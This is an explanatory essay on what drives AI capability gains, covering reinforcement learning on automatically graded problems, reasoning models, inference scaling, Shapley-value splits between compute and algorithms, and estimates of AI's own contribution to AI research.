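Reward models that imitate human taste are easy to over-optimise, but for some tasks a simple program can score the answers. A mathematics problem may have one correct number, and code either passes its tests or fails them. Training on such tasks goes roughly like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each with written reasoning and a final answer.
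2. A program gives each attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each attempt's points with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. It repeats this with many other problems.

In GRPO, step 3 subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a right attempt gets the same +1.73, even those in a mistaken step, because the program checked only the final answer. But over many attempts, useful steps turn up more often in the right ones.

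Training a model to imitate its own right answers can teach it to reason at length without anyone telling it to. Suppose a model answers immediately in 90% of its attempts and is right in 20% of those. In the other 10%, it works through the problem and checks the result, and is right 60% of the time. Long attempts then make up a quarter of its right answers, so one round of training raises their share of all attempts from 10% to 25%. Three more rounds raise it to 50%, 75% and then 90%. Accuracy rises from 24% to 56% because the model makes long attempts more often, not because it gets better at either kind. In real training, the attempts themselves also improve.

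The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If its chance of solving a problem is 1%, eight attempts will include at least one success about 8% of the time, and 64 attempts about 47% of the time. Better pretraining raises that chance, which makes this later stage more productive.

OpenAI's first reasoning models were o1-preview and o1. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes their training as some combination of reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data. On problems from the programming site Codeforces, o1-preview did better than 62% of human competitors, while GPT-4o did better than 11%.

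### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o and o3 are close to a natural experiment, because the base models behind them predict text almost equally well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores are from Anthropic's version of the ECI, and Epoch AI's own index is consistent with them. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o as a new record for models without reasoning, so it scored above the previous record, GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6. The score for o3 must have been below 150.0, the record GPT-5 set a few months later. GPT-4o and o3 are therefore less than 22.4 points apart on Epoch AI's index. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra led that index in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

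GPT-4.5, which doesn't use long reasoning, gives an idea of how much extra pretraining helped at the time. Its far larger pretraining run put it 10 points ahead of GPT-4o, which is less than half of o3's lead over GPT-4o.

But the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 reflects more than reinforcement learning. The models came out almost a year apart, so OpenAI had time to improve its fine-tuning data and other methods. Epoch AI considers it very possible that OpenAI also built o3 on a newer base model, GPT-4.1. And o3 uses much more computation per answer. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is a better comparison, since the loss is the same and less time had passed, and it still added 15.5 points.

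Anthropic's gain was smaller. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140, as oaoage also reports. Only 3.7 Sonnet had a mode for extended reasoning.

### As large a step as the transformer?

In August 2025 Epoch AI tried to express the value of reasoning as a compute-efficiency gain by estimating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models, plotted against their training compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's compute.

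Suppose a model without reasoning scores 50% and, according to the curve, 10 times the compute would raise the score to 73%, 100 times to 88%, 1,000 times to 95% and 10,000 times to 98%. A reasoning model that scores 73% then has a tenfold gain. The estimate becomes very unstable near the top of the test, because raising the score from 95% to 98% multiplies the gain by ten.

The gain for o1 was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, estimated gains ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. Epoch AI concluded that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That conclusion is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold saving, but not with Gundlach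 and colleagues' experiments, which suggest a saving of hundreds or thousands of times in large training runs.

Epoch AI calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious". It fitted the curve to only a few models, and some might have seen the test questions in training. It also attributed the earlier models' gains from better pretraining methods to compute, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. Most importantly, the calculation includes only training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

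Reasoning improved scores on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, usually by more than 5 percentage points. About 10% showed essentially no improvement, including a creative-writing test and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Fiction is hard to grade automatically, which may be why training helped less there. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so reasoning could help with a smaller share of real work than of benchmarks.

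### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5's pretraining would have used 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, that would be roughly 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

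GPT-4.5 was disappointing at coding despite the large amount of compute used to train it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and had seen this as a disaster.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that post-training had become a better investment than pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For GPT-4.5, that might mean $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate.

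OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training problems, and that waiting would have put it at a disadvantage to competitors. GPT-5 probably took more compute in total to develop than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and most of that went to experiments and other work outside the final training run.

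Post-training was a bargain partly because spending on it started so small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million becomes $200 million in eight months, and further increases then cost as much as scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's falling losses in 2026 are consistent with that expectation.

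Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used under 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 in 2025.

### Which measures sped up

If reasoning was such a large advance, progress should have accelerated after 2024. It did on three of the four measures that Epoch AI compared in April 2026:

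- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time
- an index that combines several mathematics tests

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the older results and checked how well each predicted the newer ones. On these measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

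The fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning problems of WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real change.

The timing also doesn't exactly match the arrival of reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier's pace on the ECI rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. The exact dates of these changes are uncertain, but something besides reasoning may have contributed to the faster pace on the ECI.

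All three accelerating measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in thousands of open-weight models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. Base models were already close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, so post-training had added little there, but they were far below it on mathematics and following instructions. The estimated score also kept rising from one period to the next in mathematics, while it stayed about the same on four of the six tests. On those four, developers mostly needed more pretraining compute to get a higher score.

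### How much comes from longer answers

A developer pays for extra training once but pays for longer reasoning every time the model uses it. If $20 million of extra training improves a billion answers, it adds 2 cents to the cost of each. If reasoning makes a 1-cent answer 30 times as long, it adds 29 cents to the cost of that answer, however many answers the company sells.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate gains due to post-training from gains due to longer answers. Ord used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7's scores lay on a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens that the older model used. The gap between the line and the older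 model's score at that point is the gain from training when answers are equally long, and the rest of the improvement is due to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain to training and half to computing longer at answer time, but it had counted the whole improvement of Claude 3.7 without extended reasoning as a gain from training. That version also wrote more tokens, which Ord's method corrects for.

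On the MATH test, reasoning up to 30 times as long raised scores by 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, an answer that first cost 1 cent would cost 10 cents after a 19-point gain and a dollar after a 38-point gain. Ord worries that such progress will become too expensive, since AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve customers than to train models.

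The result comes from only one pair of models, and the straight line can't continue to 100%. The gain attributed to longer answers also depended on training. The older model had not learned to use such long reasoning, so giving it 30 times as many tokens would probably have helped much less.

### Bigger tasks or more effort

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that most recent progress has probably not come from unsustainable spending on inference. It separates two reasons why the cost per task can rise. A model may use more compute on the same task, or it may do larger tasks that would also cost more if people did them.

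Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour. One model can do one-hour jobs for $5, and its successor can do eight-hour jobs for $40. The cost per job has risen eightfold, but it is still 5% of the programmer's fee. A model that cost $600 for the eight-hour job would be at 75% of the fee, and another increase in computing time could make it more expensive than the programmer.

Redwood Research plots the length of tasks a model can do against its cost as a share of the human cost. If a new model can do longer tasks at the same low share, developers can repeat the improvement, but gains that require a higher share will eventually reach a limit. It suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But its charts use invented data to explain the idea, so they can't confirm this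 suspicion.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested checking whether the cost of inference is doubling faster than the length of tasks that models can complete. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports METR's finding that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, or about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would become more expensive relative to people only if the cost of tasks at the limit of a model's ability grew more than tenfold a year.

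Ord and Redwood Research mostly address different questions. Ord studied the first step from ordinary models to reasoning models, comparing two models on the same test questions, so the extra tokens reflected more effort rather than larger tasks. Redwood Research looks at changes from one reasoning model to the next, which Ord calls the more important comparison still to be made. The gains from the first step could have come mainly from longer answers, and later gains mainly from better models.

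### Equal cost and equal performance

Two comparisons are needed to tell whether a model has improved or is only spending more. One holds the cost per task fixed and compares performance. The other holds performance fixed and compares the cost. Suppose two models have these scores on the same test:

| Cost per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 45% |
| $1 | 42% | 60% |
| $10 | 42% | 75% |

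An advertisement might compare the old model at 10 cents with the new one at $10, a gain of 35 points for 100 times the cost. At an equal cost of 10 cents, the new model is only 5 points better, which is the comparison that corresponds to Ord's calculation. At $10 it is 33 points better, because the old model gains only 2 points from the extra spending. The models can also be compared at equal performance. To score 42%, the old model needs up to $1 and the new one less than 10 cents. The old model doesn't reach 60% at any budget in the table.

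*The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell about five- to tenfold a year for leading models. At that rate, an ability that costs 30 times as much because of long reasoning would return to the original price in one and a half to just over two years. Better algorithms explain only part of the fall; better hardware and competition between sellers also contributed. Thompson also warns that much of the progress at the top of the benchmarks was possible only with more costly models, so the newest abilities can stay expensive while older ones get cheaper.

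MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models with more training compute score higher at any given amount of inference compute, and that every model's performance levels off beyond some number of tokens. On some tasks, longer reasoning makes answers worse. Within those limits, a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it.

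Spending less on training and more on inference is worthwhile only for a model that few people use. Suppose a company cuts its training bill from $100 million to $10 million and customers expect equally good answers. If serving them would have cost $3.75 million with the $100 million model, the extra inference costs 24 times that, or $90 million, which cancels the saving. A company with a larger inference bill would save money by spending more on training.

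MIRI notes that developers can also use long reasoning to generate good training data for a stronger model. Training on that data improves the model's weights, so it may need only a few steps to reach answers that took its predecessor many.

### Tools and agent software

A model can also do more when it has a calculator, a search engine or a computer to run code on. Agent software connects the model to these tools. It sends the model a task, carries out the action the model selects, returns the result and continues this way until the task is finished. It also controls which information from earlier steps is included in the model's input.

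In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in about 100 fields. This was more than 3 percentage points higher than its score without tools, so the same model gave over a fifth more correct answers when it could use them.

Gains from better agent software are hard to separate from gains from inference compute, because an agent that searches and retries also generates more tokens. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made separate forecasts for agents with and without carefully optimised software, tools and prompts. Its cautious forecast assumed neither optimised software nor extra inference compute, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't measure the effect of the software alone.

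Gains from tools and long reasoning support the no-regression argument less strongly than gains in the weights, because they are easier to reverse. Better software can improve an old model without any training, but a company can also remove a tool or shorten the reasoning, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026.

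## How credit is divided among the sources

Long reasoning helps most when a model has been trained to use it, and the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute. When causes strengthen each other in this way, a claim such as "half of AI progress came from hardware" is ambiguous. It could mean that better hardware alone would have produced half of the gain, or that half of the gain would disappear without it, and these two shares can differ greatly.

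### Two causes and 40 points

Suppose more compute alone would raise a model's score by 10 points and a better algorithm alone would raise it by 5, but both together would raise it by 40. Compute alone would produce 25% of the combined gain. But without the extra compute, only 5 of the 40 points would remain, so 87.5% of the gain depends on it. The corresponding figures for the algorithm are 12.5% and 75%.

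As in the SAT experiment, adding the causes one at a time doesn't settle the matter, because the second one also gets the credit for the combination:

| Order | Points credited to compute | Points credited to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10 | 30 |
| Algorithm first | 35 | 5 |
| Average | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. With more causes, the calculation averages over every possible order (six for three causes, 24 for four). The values always add up to the whole gain.

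The separate effects of compute and the algorithm add up to 15 points. The other 25 come from their interaction and disappear if either is removed, so they can't be credited to one cause alone. Shapley values assign 12.5 of these points to each cause. This even split is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that exactly half of the interaction came from compute.

### Compute and algorithms from 2012 to 2023

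Ho and colleagues divided the credit for progress in language models in two ways. The simpler one uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. From 2014 to 2023, training compute grew about a million-fold, and better algorithms had the same effect as up to 22,000 times more compute, so effective compute grew by a factor of up to about 22 billion. Epoch AI's summary of the research puts the contribution of algorithms at roughly half that of compute.

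The figures themselves suggest a smaller gap. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed

ln 22,000 / ln 1,000,000 = 10.0 / 13.8 ≈ 72%

as much as compute, which leaves compute with 58% of the total. The underlying growth rates give nearly the same answer, since compute doubled about every six months and algorithmic efficiency about every eight. "Twice as much" is therefore a generous rounding in favour of compute.

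The second way uses Shapley values. Ho and colleagues' equation predicts a model's perplexity from its size, its data and its date, and they calculated how much each factor reduced perplexity between pairs of well-known models. Adding up their figures for weights and data, and separately for the more efficient use of each, gives these shares:

| Change | Larger models and datasets | Better algorithms |
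|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Algorithms get a smaller share of the credit in later pairs. Ho and colleagues suspect that spending on compute grew so fast that it outweighed everything else. They doubt that researchers were running out of ideas, because algorithmic progress did not clearly slow after 2018.

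Algorithms get more of the credit in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* attributes 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to larger datasets. It credits algorithms with 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and a later network, ResNeXt-101. In image recognition too, compute mattered more in later years.

Both divisions leave out post-training and count better data as better algorithms. The division for language models may also understate the transformer's contribution. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with about a fifth of all algorithmic gains, but they add that it may have let companies use more compute productively. If so, part of the gain attributed to larger models in the table comes from the interaction between the transformer and scale.

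### Does any company have a secret sauce?

Companies differ in skill as well as in budget. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and converted them to log-odds. For a score p, that is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. They then fitted this equation:

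log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress shared by the whole field. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage at the same compute and date, called the "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to one model.

Mertens and colleagues first used Shapley values to explain why the 809 scores differ. Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation, developers for 14%, and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Shared progress accounts for so little partly because it raises the scores of all models from the same period, so it cannot explain differences among them. Over the whole period, it raised scores as much as 7.5 times more compute would have.

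To explain growth over time, the researchers compared the best model of the first year with the best of the last nine months. They also compared the first model to reach a modest score with the smallest model that reached it later. The table shows the change in log-odds due to each source.

| Source | Frontier: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Below the frontier: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
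| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. Extra compute alone would have raised it further, to about 89%. Below the frontier, the score hardly changed (16.6% and 18.0%), but the later model needed only a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to that reduction.

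Mertens and colleagues also report that compute's share of the best model's score rose from 77% to 88%. These percentages are less informative than the changes in the table because they depend on how much compute counts as the starting point. They come from adding up the terms of the equation for a single model, and a logarithm has no natural zero.

### What that division leaves out

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips and days used implies 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 7 to 33 times less. With these lower figures, the same equation would attribute 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 points to compute, which would still be the largest source but no longer enough on its own. The −1.3 for the individual model would mostly disappear, so GPT-4.5 would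 look less wasteful. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any models whose compute estimates came from the source they used for GPT-4.5, and scale remained the main driver at the frontier.

The result below the frontier also omits some compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training the smaller version to imitate it. The 10^21.4 FLOP attributed to Minitron is far too little to include the larger model's training, so some of Minitron's apparent efficiency comes from compute that Nvidia had already used on that model. Teacher models and good datasets may also explain other developers' advantages. Microsoft has one of the largest advantages, equivalent to using 60 times more compute with a typical small developer's methods, and its Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic text.

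Skill also varies within a company. After allowing for compute, developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. In a separate analysis of mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. Some developers may have trained specially for mathematics, and others may have been lucky.

Mertens and colleagues' largest omission is reasoning models, which they excluded because nobody had recorded how much compute the models used to answer. When they added the ten reasoning models they had, including o1, frontier progress depended less on training compute. Their data also end before GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and scored higher. The finding that scale drives the frontier therefore fits the period up to early 2025 better than 2026.

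### When one source produces another

Shapley values assume that each cause could have occurred without the other. In the 40-point example, the calculation includes a case with the better algorithm and the old amount of compute. But researchers find algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. If they could not have found this one without the extra chips, the algorithm alone adds nothing. Counting compute first still gives compute 10 points and the algorithm 30, but counting the algorithm first gives the algorithm 0 and compute 40. The averages become 25 points for compute and 15 for the algorithm. The new assumption changes the split even though the test scores stay the same.

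Most of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2025 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Money is also a common cause of several sources of progress, because the same investment pays for chips, researchers and data.

Hardware can also influence which ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are the standard example. Researchers knew the main method for training them by the 1980s, but the networks came to dominate only after 2012, by which time people had begun training them on graphics chips built for video games.

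The transformer may be another winner of this lottery. During training, an LSTM has to process a passage one token at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens at once, which suits chips that do thousands of operations in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's advantage in operations rather than hours, so their figures leave out this benefit. A company with many of these chips gained more from the transformer than the figures suggest, and part of the credit belongs to the chips. The idea is hard to test, however, because a rival to the transformer might need a different kind of chip, and few companies would pay to develop one for an unproven design.

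Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but the programs stopped improving, and general methods that could use far more computation, such as search and learning, overtook them.

In the example, suppose a rival algorithm full of expert rules adds 12 points with the old amount of compute and brings the total gain to 25 with more compute. The general algorithm adds only 5 points at first but brings the total to 40. Anyone who tests both with the old amount of compute will choose the expert rules. In Sutton's view, a method's most valuable property is its interaction with compute, which can't be credited to either the algorithm or the compute alone.

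Some evidence fits the lesson. Mohri and colleagues found that careful filtering of web text helped small models, while larger ones eventually did better on the unfiltered text. But the newer SAT-solving programs beat the older ones even on a computer from 1999, so better algorithms can also bring large gains without more compute.

### Is compute the bottleneck on research?

If good ideas depend on compute, a company with many researchers and few chips will make slow progress. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important advances have depended on compute. Josephson's team sorted the advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring little or no benefit, or even do harm, until models are large.

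Tests on small models can understate an idea's value. For example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, seemed to offer little in 2019 because researchers tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became valuable once models grew large enough to run short of memory.

The team also tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, and three compute-independent methods together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. For compute-dependent advances, chiefly the transformer, Josephson cites gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, and suggests that they account for perhaps 99% of the total. That percentage depends on how the gains are combined. On a logarithmic scale, a 50-fold gain combined with a 3.5-fold gain accounts for 76% of the total.

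The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that both better methods and computing power matter. US export controls limited its developer's access to the best chips, and its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Clever methods made up for much of the shortage. But according to Josephson, the most useful of those methods work best at large scale, so a developer with very few chips might never have discovered their value.

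Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips. This weakens the objection, but Josephson also narrows the original claim by conceding that mid-sized experiments may be enough to find the big ideas.

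Josephson's evidence has limits too. The team classified advances partly by which published models had used them, and did not test each one at several scales. It also left out post-training, which often needs many experiments on smaller models.

The past may also be a poor guide because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests, growing compute may have led researchers to develop methods that suit large scales. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount. The history could therefore reflect what researchers chose to work on rather than a law about where good ideas come from.

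The dispute matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress explains that such forecasts depend on the returns to research effort. In a simple version, let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose also that the number of chips is fixed, and that doubling efficiency allows twice as much AI labour to run on them. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

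- If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and progress accelerates.
- If r is 1, each takes equally long.
- If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and the process gradually slows.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Some are based on software progress of only threefold a year, and a higher rate would make acceleration more likely. But they also leave out the dependence of new methods on compute, and including it would make acceleration less likely. Epoch AI's newsletter does not say which correction is larger, and calls the evidence for a compute bottleneck suggestive but shaky.

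### How much has AI contributed?

AI systems are a newer source of progress, and estimates of their contribution in late 2026 seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, though about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

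Automating one part of a job can have little effect on the whole. If programming takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 73% as long as before. The gain is even smaller if the researchers spend the saved time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

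The two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a lot without making progress accelerate. Suppose each advance takes twice as much work as the last, and AI doubles the work that researchers get done. Progress then continues at the same pace, although it would be half as fast without AI. The October report compares the pace with the past, while Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing it with what his staff could have done without AI. He was also explaining a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October findings deserve more weight because they come from a formal risk assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was giving a general judgment in an interview and has an interest in presenting the lab as advanced.

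METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, probably mainly because of AI, which suggests a larger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up and says METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the idea that compute already limits research at Anthropic, though the company withheld much of the evidence. Google DeepMind may have had less to gain from AI help than Anthropic, or made less use of it.

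AI systems still do poorly at much of this research on their own. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or designing a network, that about 60 AI researchers had contributed. Each task gives the model a working program to improve, and the score is the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the model closes. If the starting program solves 11% of problems and the model's version solves 74%, the model has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points, for a score of 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, averaging 29.7%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

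Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, but some of their tasks define a perfect score as zero loss, which no model of ordinary text can reach. By that standard, OpenAI's progress from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to the 0.76 of its 2026 models would score only 16%, even though it took a large company more than three years. A score of 6% on a pretraining task could therefore be a useful contribution. The test also measures agents working alone, whereas Google DeepMind says people still take part in most of its work.
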